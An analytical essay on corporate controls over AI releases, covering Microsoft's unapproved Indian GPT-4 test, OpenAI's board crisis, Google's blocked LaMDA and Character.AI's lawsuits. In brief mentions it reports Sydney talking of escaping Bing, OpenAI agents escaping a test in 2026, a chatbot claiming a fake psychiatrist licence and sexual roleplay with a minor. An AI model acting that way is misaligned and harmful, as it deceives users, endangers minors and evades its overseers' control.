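In late 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India access to an early version of GPT-4, months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The companies' joint board had not approved the test, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Windows Central. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, also found that Microsoft had not completed a required safety review. The New Yorker calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, but Microsoft later confirmed that it was GPT-4.

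Microsoft's 2023 description of the board's remit would cover this test, since members of the public were using an unreleased model. Microsoft could perhaps have argued that a limited test was not a release, and the rules in force in 2022 may have been worded differently. Even so, at least one OpenAI employee called the test "the breach".

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates the public test to November 2022. According to Futurism, testers were describing problems on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum by the end of that month, more than two months before the Western launch. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to their posts the following February, when Western users were running into similar behaviour. In the best-known case, which Fortune (2023) describes, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney and sent a New York Times columnist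 messages about escaping from the search engine and being in love with him. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns.

The link between these complaints and GPT-4 rests mainly on timing. Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for about two years, so a different model may have produced the replies. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft received the kind of warning that a safety review is meant to find, and still launched a chatbot with similar faults.

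Microsoft's public statements changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". It told Digital Trends, which had asked about tests in India and Indonesia, that Sydney was an old code name for a feature it had started testing more than a year before. Both statements could be accurate, since GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, but neither identified the model Indian users had been talking to in November 2022. Later Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. Microsoft then confirmed that they had, according to the Indian outlet Madhyamam. The evidence that the tests used GPT-4 therefore includes Microsoft's own admission, as reported in the press, as well as the accounts of unnamed insiders.

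The 2023 document for the British government also described step by step how Microsoft had launched Bing Chat. It listed extensive testing with OpenAI, further rounds of testing on the product before a "limited release preview", and a gradual release. It left out the Indian test, so an official who read it could easily have concluded that the public first used the chatbot only after all the testing was done.

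It is less clear whether OpenAI objected in advance. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded without clearance, but also that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. These claims can all be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership, or if it came before anyone had settled on a test. OpenAI reportedly also urged Microsoft to delay the February launch of Bing Chat, so the account may have merged two warnings. Microsoft either ignored OpenAI's advice or ran the test without giving the joint board a chance to advise on it.

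### What OpenAI's directors were told

OpenAI's board learned of the breach in India by accident, when an employee took a director, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to the New Yorker. The Wall Street Journal's account is much the same, though the two investigations may have relied on some of the same sources. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the incident "was kind of completely ignored", which suggests that Microsoft faced no consequences.

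In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account, summarising a book excerpt by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders.

This failure differed from the Indian test, where a partner acted without the joint board's approval, because here OpenAI's own chief executive misreported the joint board's decisions to the directors who were supposed to oversee him. The error does not show that OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval. Altman might also have made an honest mistake, for instance by treating a pending decision as settled. But the directors could not tell an honest mistake from a deliberate misstatement while he was their main source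 of news about the joint board.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar episode in sworn testimony. She was deposed in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who alleged that the company had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board, which reviewed new models before release. She testified that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Her account is better evidence than an anonymous one in the press because she spoke under oath about her own experience. It is still one person's recollection of a disputed conversation, and it does not bear directly on the Indian test.

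At the 2026 trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified for two and a half hours, much of it about the weekend in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Piedmont Exedra also reported that on another day Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman both suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

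Mowshowitz found the New Yorker investigation mostly fair but thought it tended to make events look suspicious. That caution is reasonable for any one of these stories, but together they point to a simple weakness in the design. The directors learned of the joint board's work through the chief executive, who had commercial reasons to want models released. The joint board could easily have sent its decisions straight to the directors of both companies, and Toner and McCauley would then not have needed luck or a helpful employee to learn what had happened.

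### Why the joint board could advise but not stop

When OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test in July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service they had been running on. It could not do the same with Bing, because Microsoft had a copy of the model, ran the servers and controlled which users had access. Microsoft also owned the machines on which OpenAI trained its models, which were part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The joint board could advise Microsoft not to run the test, but somebody at Microsoft had to act on that advice.

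OpenAI had other ways to respond, but all had serious drawbacks. It could have withheld later models, but this would probably have broken its agreement with Microsoft, which supplied its money and computers. A lawsuit would have been far out of proportion to a small test in one country. A public complaint would have damaged a product in which OpenAI also had an interest. A company in this position will usually overlook a minor breach, and its partner will know that.

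A joint board would have worked better with small penalties that OpenAI could impose without much harm to itself. For example, the contract could have delayed Microsoft's access to the next model by a month after any unapproved release, or required the company that broke the rule to notify both companies' directors within days. OpenAI could also have kept the weights on servers under its own control until the joint board approved a release, although that would have been awkward because Microsoft owned the data centres.

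The contract gave Microsoft more power over OpenAI's safety commitments than the joint board gave OpenAI over Microsoft's releases. OpenAI's charter included a "merge-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with and start helping another careful developer that was close to AGI. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made preserving this clause his top safety demand during negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal was closing, he discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. According to the New Yorker, Altman denied it existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this. If the account is right, Microsoft had an enforceable veto over one of OpenAI's most important safety promises.

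The Indian test may have done little harm. GPT-4 was not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and Microsoft may well have run its own checks before the test. Mowshowitz thinks the test had permanent effects because it put the idea of Sydney into the data that developers use to train later models. That seems too much to blame on the Indian test alone, since the February launch put Sydney on the front page of the New York Times and must have generated far more text about it.

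The bigger worry is that Microsoft could do the same with a more capable model. A partner with the weights can take a model at an early stage, give it less safety training than the original developer would, and put it into a product. If OpenAI held back a model because of safety test results, that would then achieve little unless Microsoft held it back too. The same is true for any developer that gives its weights to a large customer or investor.

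### The limit on Microsoft's own AGI work

The Decoder reports that the companies' earlier agreement also ruled out independent AGI development by Microsoft until 2030. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the restriction as a ban on pursuing AGI without OpenAI. When they announced new terms in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI both said that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". This supports the reports indirectly, because the companies would be unlikely to have announced it as a change if Microsoft had already been free to do it.

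Microsoft could still train some models under the ban. In its 2023 document, it promised to have independent experts test any new, highly capable models it might train, including for biological and cyberattack risks. It therefore expected to build some large models of its own while the restriction was in force. This would have made the limit hard to apply, because nobody can say exactly when work on a capable general model becomes work on AGI.

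The earlier terms probably restricted Microsoft partly by model size. *Microsoft gains AGI independence under new deal with OpenAI* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, responded to the new terms by saying that the company must now "train frontier models of all scales", using its own compute and data. The remark suggests that Microsoft had previously kept its models below a certain scale. A limit on scale is easier to apply than a limit on AGI, because scale can be measured, while people disagree about what counts as AGI. But OpenAI would still have needed someone inside Microsoft's data centres to measure it.

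### What changed in October 2025

The new agreement allows Microsoft to build AGI without OpenAI. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within compute thresholds. The companies did not publish the figures but said the thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

A limit set far above the size of current training runs has no effect until runs grow to reach it. If the threshold is *k* times the size of the largest current run, and the largest runs grow by a factor of *g* each year, the limit starts to matter after ln *k* / ln *g* years. If runs grow fourfold each year, a threshold ten times the size of the largest run in October 2025 would begin to restrain Microsoft after about 20 months, in mid-2027. A threshold a hundred times the size of that run would not restrain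 Microsoft until early 2029. These dates are illustrations, since outsiders know neither the threshold nor the future growth rate, but the new limit could leave Microsoft free for years to build on OpenAI's work at the frontier.

According to The Decoder, Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's models and products, which now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, subject to safety requirements. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end sooner, in 2030 or when AGI is officially recognised. That earlier end date does not apply to model architecture, weights, or the code for running and fine-tuning models, because the agreement does not define them as research methods. A rival team would need these to make its own version of a model.

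The compute threshold depends on whether Microsoft has used OpenAI's property, which OpenAI would find hard to prove. Training directly from OpenAI's weights would be a clear case. But a Microsoft researcher who has read OpenAI's confidential methods would still know them when starting a supposedly independent project. Microsoft could also train a new model partly on the output of an old one, and the two companies might disagree about whether that counted as using OpenAI's property. The compute accounts that Dean and Larsen proposed would help because they record the code and data behind each job, but OpenAI would need the right to have them audited.

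Under the agreement, OpenAI can no longer decide alone that it has reached AGI. An independent panel of experts must verify any such claim. This protects Microsoft from a premature declaration, which would cut short its rights to OpenAI's research methods and end revenue sharing. The panel could also be useful for safety, since OpenAI has a financial interest in whether AGI is declared. But it does not decide whether anyone should build or release AGI.

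In a later joint statement, which also covered OpenAI's collaboration with Amazon, the two companies left unchanged the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved. Microsoft added that the partnership was meant to leave both companies room to work independently.

### Microsoft's superintelligence team

Microsoft soon used its new freedom. In November 2025 it formed a team under Suleyman to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. This is a rival team at a partner company, and OpenAI has very little control over it. The team has its own staff and money, and it uses Microsoft's computers. If it builds models without OpenAI's intellectual property, even the compute thresholds do not apply.

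Microsoft can still restrain the team through its own safety process. In 2023 this included a Responsible AI Council, chaired by Microsoft's president and chief technology officer, and testers independent of the product teams. These people control the release of Microsoft's products in a way that OpenAI never could, provided that senior management supports them. The Indian test is some reason for doubt, since Microsoft had set up a joint review and then gone ahead without it. But the test happened before Microsoft published its 2023 commitments, and the company may have tightened its procedures since.

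### Did the contract hold?

The evidence suggests that the limit on AGI work held until the companies removed it. Microsoft negotiated to end the limit instead of ignoring it, and Suleyman spoke of training at all scales as something Microsoft still had to do. This evidence is fairly weak, because OpenAI could not see every job in Microsoft's data centres and might have missed a small project.

Unsurprisingly, Microsoft respected this limit more than it respected the joint board. The contract protected Microsoft's valuable rights to OpenAI's models, which a serious breach could have put at risk. Microsoft also gave up little by accepting the limit while OpenAI was giving it some of the best models in the world. And although a training run is easy to hide, Microsoft would have had to sell an AGI system to make money from it, and OpenAI would then have found out. By contrast, the Indian test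 offered Microsoft an immediate advantage in the race to launch a chatbot, and the joint board had no known penalty to deter it.

But the limit lasted only as long as both companies wanted it. It was due to run until 2030, but OpenAI gave it up more than four years early as part of a wider commercial settlement. In return, OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies and kept Microsoft from having rights to its consumer hardware. It also completed its conversion into a for-profit company that month. OpenAI may have thought the exchange worthwhile, and the clause was probably meant to protect its business. Anyone who relied on the clause to limit the number of AGI developers had no say in ending it. A contract could offer more lasting protection if ending the restraint required the consent of an outside party, such as a regulator.

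## Google's blocked chatbot and the founding of Character.AI

Google refused for years to let the public use a chatbot developed by two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, so they left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI. They had to start again without a copy of the model, unlike Microsoft, which could ignore its joint safety review with OpenAI because it already had one. They still put a similar product online within about a year. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's technology and brought both men back.

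### From side project to LaMDA

De Freitas began the chatbot around 2018 as a side project while working on YouTube. He wanted it to imitate human conversation more closely than any earlier program, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The project, first called Meena, stayed secret until January 2020. Some colleagues were already uneasy about chatbots because Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce statements supporting Hitler.

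*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) was the first public description of Meena. (Adiwardana is De Freitas, who published under another of his surnames.) The model had 2.6 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Google trained it for 30 days on 2,048 cores of its own AI chips, or about 1.5 million core-hours.

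To test Meena, the researchers asked people to chat with it about anything they liked and to label whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to someone who loves tennis, but it would fit almost any remark, so it doesn't count as specific. The score is the average of the percentage of replies labeled sensible and the percentage labeled specific. Meena scored 79%, human conversation partners 86%, and the best of the older chatbots 56%. Neither label measured safety, so a chatbot could have scored well while giving dangerous advice. The researchers had, however, filtered offensive messages out of the training data.

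The paper also found that versions of Meena that predicted the next word better were better at conversation. Prediction accounted for 93% of the variation in their conversation scores. Developers already knew how to improve prediction with larger models and more data, so competitors could use the finding to build better chatbots.

Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, then joined the project. The team renamed it LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. *LaMDA* (2022), which appeared after both men had left Google, describes a model with up to 137 billion parameters, more than 50 times as many as Meena. Making the model larger improved its conversation but did less for its safety and factual accuracy, which gives some support to Google's caution. The researchers also trained a filter on human ratings to screen possible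 replies for harmful suggestions and unfair bias, and they considered the results promising.

### What Google refused, and why

The Meena team first asked for a limited release like the one for GPT-2, when OpenAI let researchers use a version of the text generator before the public. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told reporters that Meena had not met the safety and fairness standards in the AI principles Google had adopted in 2018. Google's public announcement of Meena, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), gave safety and bias challenges as the reason for not offering an outside research demonstration. It said Google might share the trained model in the coming months.

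De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, but executives would not let the public try it, even as a demonstration. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, but the audience could not talk to it.

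A Google spokesman later said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had held it back for "various reasons" over the years. Current and former employees told reporters that executives feared for Google's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue. Shazeer said in an interview published in January 2023 that the two men had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

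Safety and reputation often require the same decision, since a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice harms both the teenager and the company. But when a competitor releases a similar product, holding back can hurt the company's reputation more than releasing its own, even though the danger to users is unchanged.

Google's dealings with its own critics also make it doubtful that the refusals were purely about safety. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In 2022 the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May conference. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said Google dropped the plan when his claims caused controversy inside the company.

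### What the founders took with them

Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November.

Google owned LaMDA's weights and code, and the chips that had trained it. The founders could take what they knew, much of which was already public, including the transformer design and the Meena results. People who sued Character.AI later alleged that Google had contributed more, including intellectual property and the original version of the underlying model. Google denied creating any part of the product, and no court decided the matter.

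Shazeer's contract with Google also restricted what he could do after leaving, according to lawyers for Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued both companies. The restriction is blacked out in the public version of their court filing. Google apparently did not enforce it, and California, where both companies are based, voids most clauses that stop people from joining or founding a competitor.

The founders quickly found other funding to replace Google's. In a sworn declaration attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), a statement to the US Senate, Shazeer says the company raised about $43 million from five main investors by December 2021, enough to last until early 2023. It raised about $150 million more in March 2023, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports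 that the second round valued the company at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue.

Character.AI opened to the public in 2022, so the first $43 million was enough to build and launch it. Users could create and talk to chatbots that played historical figures, fictional characters or stock types such as psychologists. According to Garcia's lawyers, nearly two million people were using it each day by 2023, for an average of two hours.

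In May 2023 Character.AI agreed to buy compute from Google Cloud, after considering another provider. Its need for compute could have given Google some influence over its former engineers. But refusing to sell it would probably have achieved little, since the founders had an alternative and their product was already popular. Google had also released its own chatbot by then.

### The lawsuits over minors

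Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. In her lawsuit, filed that October, Garcia alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that the chatbot had engaged him in sexual roleplay, and that the company had neither offered help nor alerted her when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families later sued too. A mother from East Texas told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that she had sued because the company had endangered her son's physical and mental health.

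In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. At that stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a trial, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

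Google's earlier refusal to release the chatbot now counted against it. Garcia alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the model, and that its employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words, which is close to the harm she described. Judge Conway held that these allegations could support an inference that Google actually knew Character.AI was defective, and let Garcia argue that Google had aided the company. Eric Goldman, a law professor, objected in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider what either company had done to fix the problem after 2021.

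This reasoning could affect other developers that refuse a release on safety grounds. If a team leaves and releases something similar, the developer's warnings may become evidence against the developer, at least if it then supplies or licenses the new company. Developers would then have good reason to keep their distance from such a spin-off, but also a reason to put fewer safety concerns in writing.

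Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It had added other protections for young users after the lawsuits began, but this limit came about three years after the launch. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas on undisclosed terms (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the chatbots had caused the harm or whether Google shared the blame.

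The settlements did not end the company's legal trouble. Kentucky sued it in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots had led children into self-harm. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number.

### Buying back the founders

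Google made its deal with Character.AI in August 2024, two years after the product launched and two months before Garcia sued. Google rehired the founders and members of their research team, and received a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Character.AI bought back all its outstanding shares, including Shazeer's. Google says it owns no part of Character.AI, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*.

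After the deal, in which its technical leaders left for Google, Character.AI stopped developing its own models and used open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. With open models available, the company could run its product without the people Google had hired. The chatbots that Google had been unwilling to release stayed online and had 20 million monthly users by February 2025. The licence let Google use Character.AI's technology, but nothing in the reported terms let Google decide how Character.AI treated children.

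Google would have had to make a deal in 2021 or 2022 to prevent the release. That might have cost much less, but the founders had left because they wanted to release a chatbot, and Pichai had already failed to keep them without promising that. By 2024, according to his declaration, Shazeer wanted to do fundamental AI research instead, which Character.AI was too small to support. He says he also talked to Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. He returned to Google for its computing resources once it no longer objected to public chatbots.

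The price was about 14 times the $193 million the company had raised in two funding rounds. Suppose another researcher expects to own 20% of a new company and sees a 1-in-20 chance that a former employer will pay $2.7 billion for a similar deal. Before tax, that chance alone is worth $27 million on average (0.05 × 0.20 × $2.7 billion). Shazeer also returned to Google as a co-leader of Gemini, its main AI model. If a developer regularly rehired people on such terms after they left over a blocked release, it would be paying its staff to ignore its safety process.

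Google probably did not see the deal as a safety measure. Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer* cites a Wall Street Journal report that getting Shazeer back was a key motive. PYMNTS counted at least six such deals by large technology companies between early 2024 and August 2025, so a talented founder could hope for one without any quarrel over safety. Still, the deal's effect on the next blocked team doesn't depend on Google's motive.

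The deal also did not keep Shazeer at Google for long. In June 2026, less than two years after his return, he announced he was leaving for OpenAI, where he would lead research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Google had benefited from his work on Gemini and still had its licence, but he took his knowledge to a direct competitor.

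Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for its own non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. CBS News reports that the company expected a sale by early December. It planned to close the platform if no buyer would keep it running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Lawsuits and running costs had therefore brought the product closer to closure than Google's $2.7 billion payment had.

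### Bard, and what the refusal achieved

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on technology De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on. Google released Bard that March, according to a copyright complaint from the law firm BFA Law.

Google said it often reconsiders the conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much public excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It also said LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years. That may well be true, but it does not explain why Google released Bard when it did. Google's preview of Bard contained factual errors, and its staff were still trying to stop such models from inventing answers. It seems that ChatGPT made Google willing to accept more risk, and that this mattered at least as much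 to the release as the safety work did.

Measured from January 2020 to Character.AI's launch in September 2022, the refusal delayed the public release of a chatbot like Meena by more than two and a half years. Google released its own after about three years. The delay gave Google time to work on safety filters and kept an immature product away from hundreds of millions of Assistant users. Google alone could not have delayed such a release much longer, because OpenAI was building ChatGPT independently.

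The refusal also changed who released the chatbot first. Google's spokesman said that the company had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups about releasing AI. Garcia's lawyers quote Shazeer as saying that Character.AI's founders wanted to "launch as fast as we can". It is uncertain whether Google would have protected teenagers better, but it had spent years reviewing the chatbot and had a far more valuable business to protect than Character.AI did.

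Google had good reason to keep Meena from the general public in 2020, but its refusal to allow even a limited release to researchers is harder to defend. A small trial could have produced evidence about how people behaved with the chatbot, including whether they grew too attached to it, and might have persuaded the founders to stay. When Pichai asked them to stay in 2021, he could have told them which tests LaMDA had to pass before release, but as far as is publicly known, he offered them only more work on a product with no release date.

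## Staff who leave: OpenAI's departures and the law

Departures have harmed OpenAI much more than Google, which lost two engineers over its chatbot and carried on without them. Several of OpenAI's senior researchers left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic, which became its closest competitor. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board agreed to reinstate him within five days. Two people at the centre of that dispute have since founded companies. OpenAI had few legal means of stopping any of them, partly because it is based in California, and those means exist to protect a company's business.

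### Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. They set up Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, some of whom had helped build the language model GPT-3. HotNews.ro's *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Reuters, attributes Dario Amodei's departure to worries about safety standards. The New Yorker reports that Altman denied that a clause letting Microsoft block mergers existed; if so, Amodei also had reason to distrust OpenAI's leadership. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagreed should go and carry out their own.

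OpenAI apparently made no attempt to stop them. The founders had no copy of OpenAI's weights, but they knew how to train a large language model, which few people did at the time. By May 2021 they had raised $124 million, nearly three times what the founders of Character.AI later raised in their first round.

Anthropic's early caution did not slow OpenAI down. According to a 2024 profile in Time, Anthropic finished training its first chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. Late that year, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told staff to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, according to four people cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. Shivon Zilis, then an OpenAI director, later testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the release went ahead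 without any communication with the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

If both accounts are right, OpenAI hurried because it heard about a more cautious company's unreleased product, and its own overseers had no say. OpenAI was already working on chat models and would probably have released one within months anyway. But Anthropic's founding had lasting effects on the pace of releases. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between the two companies for something like a race to build more powerful models.

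### November 2023

OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, so it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. In sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

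The memo was mainly about honesty and management, though it included a complaint about whether one model had to go through the Deployment Safety Board, the joint review body with Microsoft. The dismissal was therefore not an ordinary safety restraint, but it is the best available test of the authority of OpenAI's board, because dismissing the chief executive was the strongest measure that board had.

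The directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, and Microsoft offered to hire both men and their colleagues into a new subsidiary. OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* gave an early count of more than 700 signatures, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 out of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of Monday. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", as SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reports. Sutskever signed too. Altman was back in charge on 22 November, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats.

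Staff who resign in protest usually lose access to their employer's computers and models, as well as part of their income. Microsoft's offer would have spared OpenAI's staff most of these losses. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models and owned the data centres that trained them, and its chief technology officer publicly offered to match OpenAI's pay. The staff could have resumed much of their work within weeks, outside the nonprofit's control.

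Microsoft may not have wanted the staff to leave. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and stood to lose a lot if the company collapsed. But its offer still gave the staff somewhere to go.

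The 97% figure probably overstates how many employees thought the board was wrong. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Each new signature also made signing safer and refusing more awkward. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. She testified that Altman had at times deceived her, but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", Khaleej Times reports. Sutskever gave much the same reason for changing sides. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary" in his trial testimony. Murati and Sutskever had both supplied evidence that led to the dismissal, and both helped to reverse it without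 deciding that Altman was honest after all.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but did not think this was one.

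The collapse of OpenAI would not have stopped the research, because Altman and most of the staff would have continued at Microsoft, with the same models and no nonprofit above them. The staff's threat to leave therefore gave even a board willing to let the company collapse a reason to give in. Unless the directors expected many of the signatories to stay after all, holding out would have meant losing what control they had left.

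OpenAI's board might have kept more of the staff if it had explained why it dismissed Sam Altman. Sutskever thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and Nadella said nobody had ever given him a clear reason. Even a better board would have struggled to publish accusations based partly on private screenshots, though it could have shown them to senior staff before the announcement.

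### The approach to Anthropic

During the crisis, the remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a proposal to merge the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. The deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of the company he had left three years earlier. Drew reports that Sutskever recalled Anthropic expressing "excitement" at first. Sutskever told the court that he himself was "not excited" about the proposal.

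The talks soon failed because of what Sutskever described as practical obstacles, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He said Toner had suggested the merger, which she publicly denied. Microsoft's power to block mergers, if it still had it, could have been one of the obstacles. A merger would also not have stopped staff from leaving to work for Altman at Microsoft.

Much of this testimony comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle which account of that week is correct, because the suit was not about whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

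### The promise to help a competitor

The merge-and-assist clause that Amodei had tried to preserve during the Microsoft negotiations comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions, so it promised to help, rather than compete with, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

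This is an unusual promise for a company. If OpenAI kept it, researchers who left to build AGI more carefully would not have to race against their former employer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the promise and its cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

The promise has not bound anyone so far, mainly because OpenAI decides whether the conditions apply. It can say that a competitor does not share its values, is not careful enough, or is not ahead. The last claim is hard to disprove when the leading developers are only a few months apart. Nobody outside OpenAI has a clear right to enforce the promise, and OpenAI has not announced any of the agreements that would have set out the details. The promise never applied to Microsoft, which could have carried on using its rights to OpenAI's models.

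The suggested trigger is also least likely to apply in a close race between several companies, which is where the promise would be most useful. Suppose two developers each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. Neither has a better-than-even chance, so neither would trigger the promise, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. With four developers at 20% each, it is 59%.

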